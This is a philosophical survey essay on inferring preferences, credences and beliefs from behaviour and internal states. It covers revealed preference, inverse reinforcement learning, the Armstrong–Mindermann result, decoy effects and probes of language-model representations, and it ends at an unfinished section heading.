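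Economists also study choices from menus without prices. Amartya Sen stated two conditions for these choices, α and β. Under α, if someone picks an option from a menu, she will still pick it when other options are removed. Under β, if she would as happily pick either of two options from a menu, she won't accept one and reject the other when more options are added. If she satisfies both conditions on every menu drawn from a finite list of options, she chooses as though from a single ranking, and an observer can number the ranking to get a utility function. The numbers represent only the order of her preferences. To get a value like 0.6 for the book, the observer also needs her choices between gambles, which must satisfy the stronger axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

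### How to fit any behaviour whatever

Sen also described a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing when only one is left. This violates α, since she picks an apple from the longer menu but declines the same apple when the menu is shorter. Her choices are still reasonable, because she doesn't want to take the last apple. If the observer counts "taking the last apple" as a different outcome from "taking an apple", her choices fit a utility function again.

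An observer can rescue anyone in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a function that rewards an agent for doing whatever it in fact does:

R(s, a) = 1 if the agent does a in situation s, and 0 if it does anything else.

Every agent maximises its own version of this function, R. A thermostat does, and so does a stone rolling downhill, if rolling counts as an action. A function that assigns 0 to everything also works, since it makes all actions equally good. So the claim that something acts on a utility function rules out nothing by itself. R is also no use for prediction, because you would have to know what the agent will do in a new situation to work out R's value there.

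The claim has content only if the observer restricts what utility can depend on. Suppose a man paces between the kitchen and the hall all evening, though he could stop in either. If his utility depends only on which room he is in, and he likes one of them better, he should stay there. A utility function over rooms therefore can't make pacing his single best option. A utility function over moves can, by giving him a point for each crossing. Afriat's theorem also has content because it lets utility depend only on the goods in the basket and requires that more be better. Broome's rule about when two outcomes count as different is another such restriction. An observer can also fix the list of outcomes beforehand, as researchers do when they fit utilities to the choices of language models.

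It is often unclear whether a redescription is fair. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of people who will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. (This is Jonathan Weisberg, not the Michael Weisberg who wrote about Volterra.) Perhaps these people get a thrill from a good bargain and don't count $10 off $2,295 as one. Meacham and Weisberg accept that this explanation is available, but if utility reflects every impulse, bias and habit, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and maximising it is no achievement.

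Their complaint seems right when somebody invents the thrill after seeing the choice, but less fair when the thrill has a definite size. The groceries are 20% off and the computer is less than half a percent off. If the thrill depends on the percentage, the same person should also cross town for $2 off a $10 lunch, and an observer can check whether she does.

### Different beliefs, same choices

An observer may be unable to work out what someone believes, even when the outcomes are fixed and the person's choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Both halves of this table describe her choice.

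| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credences** | **0.5** | **0.5** | |
| Umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **Credences** | **0.8** | **0.2** | |
| Umbrella | 3.75 | 10 | 5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 20 | 4 |

To get the lower half of the table, we multiplied every utility in the upper half's rain column by 0.625 and every utility in its dry column by 2.5. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5, each act keeps the same expected utility, as would any other act we added. Credences enter the formula only as multipliers of utilities, so an observer who sees only choices can work out the products but not the credence and utility that make up each one. For any credences above zero in both columns, some set of utilities gives the same ranking.

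Suppose a woman is offered either €10 if it rains tomorrow or €10 if it stays dry, and she doesn't mind which. The natural conclusion, that she thinks rain is as likely as not, holds only if €10 is worth the same to her in either weather. If she means to spend the money at an outdoor fair that rain would spoil, €10 might be worth only a quarter as much to her on a wet day, and then her indifference shows that she thinks rain is 80% likely.

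Savage's theorem yields a single set of credences because he requires a prize to have the same utility in every state of the world. We can't tell whether a particular person meets this requirement by checking her preferences against his axioms. The upper and lower sets of credences and utilities in the table produce identical preferences, so if a person with one set satisfies the axioms, a person with the other does too, and the theorem assigns both of them the same credences. Meacham and Weisberg, who take this point from Mark Schervish and colleagues, think that people's utilities arguably do vary with the state.

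The philosopher Lyle Zynda found a further kind of freedom. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give an example of such degrees of belief. Replace each probability p by

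f = 1/(1 − p) − 2

so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 3. These numbers don't behave like probabilities at all. A coin gets 0 for heads and 0 for tails, while the certainty that it will land one way or the other gets an infinite value. But someone with these degrees of belief could make exactly the choices of an expected-utility maximiser, by weighting each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), which turns the 3 back into 0.8.

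According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda himself sees this as the same state of mind on another scale, like a temperature given in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. He counts as real only what all the representations of a person's preferences have in common. So it can be a fact that she thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg think this is too little. You would quickly choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that the gap in confidence is large in the first case and small in the second. This is a good argument that gaps in confidence have sizes, but it relies on how long people take to choose as well as on what they choose. A draft paper, *Realism and representations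 in decision theory*, discusses the underlying question of when two representations are different ways of describing the same thing. Until someone answers it, even the ordinary probabilistic description of a person has no clear meaning.

Meacham and Weisberg's main conclusion is that representation theorems can't explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. Someone could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes gets a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but doesn't change his dispositions to act. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and thinks a certain plan will put her there, but he still chooses whatever keeps her safe. A representation theorem would still assign him his old credences and utilities.

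Anyone who thinks this case impossible needs an extra assumption to connect the numbers in the theorem with states of mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is a problem whether it is an empirical claim or a definition. If it is an empirical claim, the trouble is that psychologists have plenty of evidence that people violate the axioms, and nobody has studied the perfectly consistent people who don't. If it is a definition, so that "utility" just means the number in the theorem, then most of us have no utilities, and anyone who does have them maximises expected utility automatically, so there is no point in advising her to do it.

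The same gap undermines a popular argument for expected utility as a norm. If people's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, then by the theorem they ought to choose *as if* they maximised expected utility, but this only restates the axioms. Suppose drinking a good whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones. He could still pour it down the sink without violating the axioms, as long as the rest of his choices fitted the preferences of some possible puritan. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence and utility as theoretical terms in psychology, to be judged by experiment, and to defend the norms by the usual methods of ethics.

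### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers came to this problem because they needed preferences to give to machines. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward is easy to specify in chess, where it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but much harder to specify for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a person's demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them.

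*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and a closely related branch of econometrics. Researchers in both fields assume that people choose to maximise expected reward over time, given their beliefs. They make this assumption so that they can predict behaviour in new circumstances, where a copy or summary of past behaviour is little use. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, then calculated what the same drivers would do under other taxes. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations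 improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

People don't make the same choice every time, so a typical model includes noise. The probability of an action is proportional to eᵛ, where v is the action's value to the person. If she takes the train rather than the bus on 73% of mornings, the train is worth about 1 unit more to her, because e/(e + 1) is roughly 0.73. This works well enough if her mistakes are random. If she always forgets her umbrella, an observer using this model will conclude that she dislikes umbrellas.

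Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer about a person without knowing how rational that person is. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy, a complete set of instructions for what to do in each situation, and it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume he knows the person's entire policy and how the environment works. He can then predict every action, but he still has to find the right pair of planner and reward.

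The person described at the beginning prefers a 70% chance of a holiday to a book, but prefers the book to a 50% chance of the holiday. At least three pairs of beliefs and preferences fit these choices.

| Planner | Reward for nothing, book, holiday | 70% ticket or book? | 50% ticket or book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest expected reward | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.7 against 0.6: ticket | 0.5 against 0.6: book |
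| Picks the lowest expected reward | 0, −0.6, −1 | −0.7 against −0.6: ticket | −0.5 against −0.6: book |
| Ignores rewards and follows this policy | any numbers | ticket | book |

In the second row, the person hates holidays and is very bad at avoiding them. The third row is compatible with any desires. Armstrong and Mindermann derive their first theorem from it, which states that for every policy and every reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward. They add, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, it can't rule out a reward on which its policy falls short by at least half the worst possible amount.

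Nobody would seriously propose the second or third row, but a preference for simple hypotheses does little to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose we had a program for the intended pair, a humanlike planner and a human reward. A few more lines would apply the planner to the reward and print the person's policy, and a few more would combine a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and follows that policy. The zero-reward pair therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the intended pair's, and quite possibly a shorter one. The same construction works from any pair that produces the policy, so the zero-reward pair is within a few lines of the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so simplicity gives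 almost no reason to think that the person wants R rather than its opposite.

This argument assumes a programming language in which these small operations have short code. In a contrived language, the code for the sensible pair could be a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. The result still holds under the first change. The second rules out these particular pairs, but should allow others that divide the complexity differently.

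They also conjecture, and argue informally, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the silly ones. A full account of somebody's biases would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, as Slovic and Tversky found with the Allais choices, so a sensible pair has to contain somebody's answers to such questions as well as the facts about behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but it is hard to prove because "sensible" has no exact definition here. The point about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

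### What would narrow it down?

Stuart Russell has questioned whether the result matters in practice. Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but adds that he has played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose in order to encourage her, and sometimes won by accident. We can tell these cases apart because of what we know about world champions, prize money and fathers. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such background beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We cannot infer them from any amount of observed behaviour. Since people often agree about what others want, they must share many of these assumptions.

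Armstrong later suggested that large language models could provide the assumptions, because they are trained on text in which people constantly explain one another's motives. He asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, about Kasparov's match and about an invented private game with his daughter. Its answers were that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the match, and that in the private game he probably cared more about encouraging her. This is a sensible way round the practical problem, and later models should do it better. The theorem still holds, though, because the assumptions come from the people who wrote the text. Where those people disagree, the assumptions will conflict too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. Armstrong also warns that a model may use the words "human" and "flourishing" well in a text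 without applying them to the same things in the world as we do.

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning makes a much stronger assumption, namely that the observer knows the planner. Researchers can then prove exactly how much of the reward behaviour determines. For someone who chooses with the kind of noise described above, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential", meaning an arbitrary number Φ attached to each situation. When an action takes the person from situation s to situation s′, the altered reward is

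R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the rate at which she discounts the future. Let Φ be 5 in the city centre and 0 everywhere else, and ignore discounting. A traveller now gains 5 whenever she enters the centre and loses 5 whenever she leaves it, so any trip that starts and ends outside has the same total as before. She will take the same routes whether she loves arriving and hates leaving or doesn't care about the centre at all. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to more general settings and adds a second gap: behaviour doesn't fix the reward for anything that has no chance of happening.

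An ambiguity like this may do no harm. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose checking whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question you care about. If they do, it doesn't matter which reward is the true one. For example, we can predict the traveller's routes through the same city without knowing how she feels about arriving in the centre.

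Suppose a woman walks to work rather than taking a bus that is late half the time. Walking is worth 0.5 to her. She might value a punctual bus at 1 and a late one at −1, or she might value both at 0. Either way the bus is worth 0 on average, so she walks. If the company now makes the bus punctual nine days out of ten, its value rises to 0.8 on the first hypothesis and she switches to it, but on the second its value stays at 0 and she keeps walking. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity S′-redistribution, because it shifts reward between the possible results of an action while preserving the average. It can prevent economists from predicting how people will respond to a change in circumstances, which is what they wanted preferences for. Observing the same person in several environments helps, because fewer rewards will fit her behaviour in all of them.

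*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similarly limited aim for games in which one player responds to another's strategy. When the exact reward cannot be recovered, its method searches for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

These results are useful, but they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because they all assume the planner is known. Observing behaviour in more environments wouldn't help either, because in every environment a planner that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R.

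An observer might learn more about an agent's beliefs and preferences by examining its internal algorithm as well as its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob has been playing as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but her algorithm could distinguish them. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants Bob to win. This assumes that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance, and the parts of a brain have no such labels.

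### Two accounts of the decoy effect

Sara Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* has an example in which reading the algorithm, labels aside, wouldn't be enough. A diner can have either Xi'an noodles or eggplant and slightly favours the eggplant. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always found less tasty than Xi'an noodles. She doesn't want them, but seeing all three dishes makes her lean towards the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have observed this effect in many experiments and call the unwanted option a decoy. If her choices express her preferences, she violates Sen's α, because she picks the Xi'an noodles from the longer menu but not from the shorter one.

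Andrew Howes and colleagues (2016) explain this with an agent who has a fixed, well-behaved utility for every dish but can't observe it directly. She gets only noisy samples of her utilities, plus rough impressions of which option ranks above which. An invented example shows how a decoy could then be informative. The diner estimates the eggplant's utility at 5.5 out of 10, but she has no idea about the Xi'an noodles, which could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Her best estimate for them is 5, so she orders the eggplant. Then she sees the Lanzhou noodles, about which she knows just as little, except that the Xi'an noodles are better. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 10 averages about 6.7, so her estimate for the Xi'an noodles rises above 5.5 and she orders them, even though her utilities haven't changed.

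Aronowitz calls this the structural model, and builds a rival from the same equations using an idea that Thomas Icard (2016) developed for credences. Icard's illustration is the Galton box, a board of evenly spaced pegs. Balls dropped through it pile up at the bottom in a bell curve, and each ball is in effect a random sample from that curve. But the curve isn't stored anywhere in the box, which contains only pegs. Aronowitz suggests that the diner may likewise have no hidden list of utilities to sample from. On this dispositional model, her preferences *are* her tendencies to produce one sample or another.

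No experiment on choices could favour either model, because both take in the same menus, perform the same calculations, and produce the same orders with the same probabilities. They differ only in what they call a "preference". The structural model uses the word for the diner's underlying values, and the dispositional model uses it for her tendency to sample. The models therefore also differ in how they describe her as rational. In the structural model her preferences are consistent and she makes the best decision she can with the information that gets through to her, but she may not order what she prefers. In the dispositional model she always orders in line with her preferences, but they aren't a consistent ranking of dishes.

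Aronowitz doubts that decision theory can settle the matter, because the ideal agent has no inner workings. Arguments for the axioms concern what an agent would do, such as whether it would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, and they apply equally to any mechanism that would do the same. Comparing the models by counting the ways in which each is rational would require weighing consistent preferences against choices that match preferences, and it isn't clear how to do that. A researcher who picks the model that makes people look more rational can't then cite it as evidence that people are rational.

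Brain research would help more if researchers found a clear ranking of dishes encoded in neurons, since an explanation based on tendencies to sample would then be needlessly indirect. But Aronowitz thinks the structural model doesn't predict such a ranking. The model's defenders can say that the ranking is there in some other form, and decision theory has no account of what it takes for a brain to represent a preference.

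General scientific virtues such as simplicity matter at the extremes. If people chose almost at random, the structural model would have to put nearly everything behind the noise, leaving a tiny decision-maker with hardly any information. If they were almost perfectly consistent, sampling would complicate the explanation needlessly. People seem to be somewhere in between, and psychologists disagree about where. Aronowitz thinks progress will require new norms for imperfect agents, about efficiency or partial consistency, but she doesn't say what they are.

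The choice between the models matters to anyone who wants to help the diner get what she prefers. In the structural model, there is a fact about which dish she likes better, so she may be ordering the wrong one, and a friend who knew her well could tell her so. In the dispositional model, she can't order against her preferences. A friend could still work out what she would order if she took unlimited samples, and Aronowitz tentatively thinks that order would be better by the diner's own standards.

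## What would make an attributed preference true of a system?

The two accounts of the diner predict the same orders but differ on what she prefers, so they must differ on what a preference is. Behaviourists think a preference is a pattern in someone's choices, which a utility function merely summarises. Mentalists think preferences and utilities are psychological states that cause choices. Interpretivists think someone has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of her behaviour as a whole.

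A behaviourist holds that a person values a book at 0.6, on a scale where a holiday is 1, if she chooses a ticket for the holiday when its chance of winning is above 60% and the book when it is below. A mentalist also requires something in her psychology that corresponds to the number and produces those choices. An interpretivist holds that she values the book at 0.6 if that number is part of the best overall account of her, along with her beliefs and other desires.

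### Preferences as patterns

Many economists still favour behaviourism, in the spirit of Samuelson's revealed preference. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economic models contain no claims about the brain, so brain scans can neither support nor refute them.

Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He would much rather live with her than die, and he could in fact have done so. Someone who inferred his preference from his choice alone would wrongly conclude that he preferred dying to living with her.

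Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of this. An observer does have to consider how the agent sees the options, so we should say that Romeo chose between dying and living without Juliet. But once the options are right, a preference can still be just a pattern in the choices between them. (The same concession is needed for machines. If a language model picks a holiday over a book, a behaviourist has to work out whether to describe the options as real prizes or as answers in a quiz.)

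Thoma also argues directly against mentalism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Hausman takes a preference to be a comparison of two options in the light of everything the person considers relevant, but people often choose without making such a comparison. A man may buy rye bread every week out of habit, or keep a promise simply because he made it. Decision theory would be false of him if a preference had to be an all-things-considered comparison that caused the choice, but it can describe him if a preference is a pattern in his choices. An observer can then use the pattern to infer what he cares about more fundamentally, such as the taste of rye or being reliable. Thoma thinks the same is true of utilities and probabilities.

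One objection is that if preferring rye just is choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that this takes too narrow a view of explanation, and that behaviourists should hold that we explain facts by unifying them. For example, a single utility function might cover what a household buys, how it reacts to a sale and which insurance it takes out. That would be informative, but it wouldn't by itself give us a reason to expect the pattern to continue when circumstances change.

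### Preferences as causes

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who defended mentalism in 2016, compare preferences to electrons. Physicists learn about electrons from instrument readings, but they don't think an electron is a pattern in the readings. Similarly, economists can get nearly all their evidence from choices and still have a theory about the states of mind behind them. Dietrich and List don't want to replace those states with brain processes, because two people could share a preference even if their neurons did different things, just as two computers can run the same program on different chips.

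Mentalism easily allows for facts about a preference that past choices don't reveal. Two sets of utilities fitted the woman who walks to work rather than take the unreliable bus, and a mentalist can say that one of them is already true of her. A behaviourist can say the same, provided that her preferences include what she *would* choose if the bus became punctual. The two views then disagree only about cases like the diner's, where different mechanisms would produce the same choices in every possible situation.

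Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the right reading depends on the purpose: mentalism is preferable for describing how people choose, but behaviourism is indispensable for telling them how to choose. The first claim is fairly intuitive, since a theory about real states of mind can identify what caused a choice. An example shows why someone might accept the second. Suppose 0.6 measures how strongly a person wants a book, as a real quantity in her mind. If she is cautious, she might value a half chance of the book at less than 0.3. The representation theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns numbers that a theorist constructs from preferences between gambles. If 0.6 is one of those constructed numbers, anyone who satisfies the axioms must value a half chance at 0.3. So the standard defence of expected utility as a norm works only on the behaviourist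 reading.

José Luis Bermúdez discusses an opposing argument in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009). If utility only measures preference, and choice reveals preference, the theory can require someone to make her existing preferences consistent. But it can't restrict what she does in a new situation, because whatever she picks will reveal a new preference. To advise her about a choice she hasn't made, we seem to need something that exists before she makes it. Both arguments look sound as far as they go, and together they suggest that no single reading can support everything philosophers want from the norm.

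If Okasha is right, utilities must be psychologically real in an abstracted agent that is supposed to explain behaviour, but not in a constructed agent that serves as a standard of consistency. The requirement depends on how the model is used, though, and that can change. The experimenter who got 0.6 by offering tickets at various odds has so far only summarised the person's choices. Once she uses that number to predict how far the person will walk to get the book, she is assuming that something common underlies both kinds of choice.

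### Preferences as the best interpretation

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. He thought that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour reasonable, and that they should make sense for someone with his life history. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such principles as assumptions that an observer has to add to the evidence, but for Lewis they are part of our concepts of belief and desire. On this view, the suggestion that Kasparov was trying to lose to Deep Blue fits the rest of his life so badly that it is incorrect as a description of him, not just unlikely.

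Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a more mathematical standard. A pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Suppose a diner chooses between every possible pair of 20 dishes. There are 190 pairs, so a plain list of her choices takes 190 yes-or-no answers. A ranking of the dishes takes only about 61 answers to specify, plus about 8 to identify each pair on which she departs from it. With five exceptions, the ranking and corrections take about 101 answers, so the ranking is a real pattern even though it is sometimes wrong. With 17 exceptions, they take about 197, which is longer than the plain list. A more efficient way of recording exceptions would allow more of them, but there would still be a limit. The function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does fails this test, because writing it out takes as long as listing the behaviour.

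Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions. They may attribute different beliefs and desires to someone, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact about who is right. Mentalists generally find this incredible.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretivism to language models. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power to predict behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, and how easily people can derive its predictions. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will fall, because we have no independent way of telling when it will want to. If we say that a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she won't want more after drinking a lot of it and may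 want some again tomorrow. Explaining her behaviour through atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could do the calculation.

People can also be wrong about which explanation is good. Someone might talk for an hour with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and come away sure it had beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald think a lookup table would still explain its replies better, including its mistakes.

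If you tell a modern language model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can easily predict all of this by assuming that the model believes what you told it. Attributing beliefs can also help when the model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu conflicted wildly, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would be useless. If the same happened on every subject, interpretivists would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

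Lederman and Mahowald mainly argue against the view that a language model is more like a library or a photocopier, which passes on meanings that people put into it. They argue that this view can account for new sentences, because a model can copy both words and ways of combining them from human text, but that new names are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and make up a name for him, and it wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose career is recognisably Robespierre's. Nobody had used that name for Robespierre before, so it couldn't have inherited its reference from the training text. If the model intended to refer to Robespierre, that would explain how the name refers to him. They count this as some evidence that the model has intentions, which seems fair, though one can still deny that the name refers to anybody.

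### Davidson's experiments

Donald Davidson famously held that nobody can have beliefs and desires without being largely rational. *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* (Lee 2010) shows that Davidson started out with a weaker view. In the 1950s, he and Patrick Suppes ran experiments on how people gamble. They could observe only choices, so they adapted a method of Ramsey's to infer credences and utilities from them.

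The first step is to find an event E that the subject thinks is as likely as not. Suppose she doesn't mind whether she wins $11 if E happens or $11 if it doesn't. Then

p(E)u(11) + p(not-E)u(0) = p(E)u(0) + p(not-E)u(11)

and since she would rather have $11 than nothing, p(E) must be ½. Now let u(0) = 0 and u(11) = 1. If she is indifferent between $11 on E and $4 for certain, then u(4) = ½. If she is indifferent between $4 on E and $2 for certain, then u(2) = ¼. Once the experimenter has some utilities, he can measure other credences. If she is indifferent between $2 for certain and $11 if it snows, she thinks snow has a probability of ¼. (The $11 bets follow an example of Lee's, and the other amounts are invented.)

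The method assumes that she maximises expected utility, that her preferences are transitive and don't change during the session, and that $11 is worth the same to her whatever happens. Davidson and Suppes knew they were simplifying. They said if the predictions failed, they would have to revise the model or their way of applying it. Lee compares this to Max Weber's advice on studying a stock exchange panic, which was to work out what people would have done if they had been calm, then use the panic to explain how their actual behaviour differed.

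In later experiments with Merrill Carlsmith, Davidson found that people became steadily more consistent over six sessions, although nobody rewarded or corrected them. If he assumed that each person really preferred whichever option of a pair they chose most often, almost all the inconsistencies disappeared. He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology. He later argued that attributing preferences makes sense only against a background of coherent attitudes, much as we couldn't measure length if "longer than" weren't transitive. On this view, an apparent cycle of preferences is a sign that the interpreter has made a mistake or that there are no preferences to find.

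Lee thinks he drew the wrong lesson. The results were awkward for a model with fixed preferences, but a working assumption can fail in places and still be useful. Its failures can also be hard to detect. Davidson and Suppes counted someone as indifferent between two options if she sometimes chose one and sometimes the other. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later found that people systematically reverse their choices when an experimenter describes the same gamble first in terms of gains and then losses. By Davidson and Suppes's definition, these people would have counted as indifferent. Kahneman and Tversky told people the odds and assumed that people believed what they were told, so they didn't have to look for indifference to infer credences, and they could recognise a reversal.

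Researchers who put the same choice to a language model in several wordings, and keep only the most common answer, run a similar risk. The preferences they report may be consistent only because they discarded the answers that disagreed. Lee's approach is safer here because it lets us discover that a system isn't rational. The later Davidson has a point about extreme cases, since a system that chose chaotically enough would have no preferences worth describing. But we can learn whether a system is that chaotic from its choices, using something like Dennett's count of exceptions.

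### What can researchers find inside a network?

Researchers can read and alter every number in a neural network, which they can't do with a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), use evidence gathered this way to argue that language models represent the world. They think the models satisfy five conditions drawn from philosophical theories of representation: an internal state should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection.

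Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that receives only the model's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. It was wrong 1.7% of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probe might have reconstructed the board from traces of the moves, even if the model had not. To rule this out, researchers edit the activity so that it encodes a different board. If the model's next moves change to match, the model was using the information.

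A representation isn't yet a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for whether an internal state is one:

- Accuracy: the state generally marks true statements as true, on subjects where we would expect the system to know.
- Coherence: the statements it marks as true fit together, so it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation.
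- Uniformity: the same kind of state does this job across different subjects.
- Use: the system relies on the state in producing its output.

They don't think accuracy or coherence is enough. Many internal patterns will be roughly coherent, and a pattern that is accurate on the researchers' own sentences may fail on others. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to separate true sentences from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it didn't generalise to sentences containing "not", so it hadn't detected truth in general. Later researchers did better, and one group found two directions in a model's activity, one that tracks truth generally and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* and report no consensus on whether language models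 have beliefs.

Preferences should be harder to find this way than beliefs, because they can't be accurate or inaccurate. A researcher can label "Paris is in France" as true without consulting the model. To label the model's preferences, she has to look at what it chooses, so any ambiguity in those choices will affect her probe. The other three tests still apply. She could look for an internal quantity that is higher for the options the model picks, change it, and see whether the model's choices shift as expected, including on unrelated tasks.

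A mentalist should count success as strong evidence of a preference. A behaviourist would say that success explains how the preference arises, but that the choices had already shown that the preference existed. Interpretivists don't require any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect discoveries about networks to undermine their case, just as neuroscience doesn't show that people have no beliefs. Such discoveries could still matter to them if they led to a simpler and more accurate way of predicting the model's behaviour.

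Even a detailed view of a system's mechanism can leave its interpretation open. In 2025 researchers traced how a language model writes a rhyming couplet, using a simplified copy of the model in which they could follow how one internal feature influences another. Some features represent a possible final word well before the model writes it. The philosopher Williams, whose view Friedman and Duede discuss, thinks these features resemble intentions because they concern a later result and help bring it about. But he thinks they show too little commitment. A model that is going to end a line with "hat" may write a line that would suit "cat" equally well, and the feature for "cat" influences the line too. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also make plans that leave room for an alternative.

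Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about belief. A defence lawyer may work on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this acceptance, and an internal state could pass all four tests and still be acceptance rather than belief. To tell the difference, we would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence because they think our access to a network is perfect. But Friedman and Duede seem to be right that we need to observe behaviour, since the test of use itself involves changing something inside the network and watching what it does.

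Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Programs that use a language model to write software break a task into parts, make a plan, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such a program wants to satisfy the user and believes that the bug is in a certain file. But the user sets the program's goal, the program usually remembers nothing from earlier sessions, and its training and instructions may conflict. They think the most serious problem is that a slight change of wording can make a language model behave quite differently.

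They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. Almost any answer can be seen as an attempt to please somebody, so the second reply is informative only if we specify beforehand what the user would like, and then check that the model does that and not something else.

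### The motives of the Hugging Face agents

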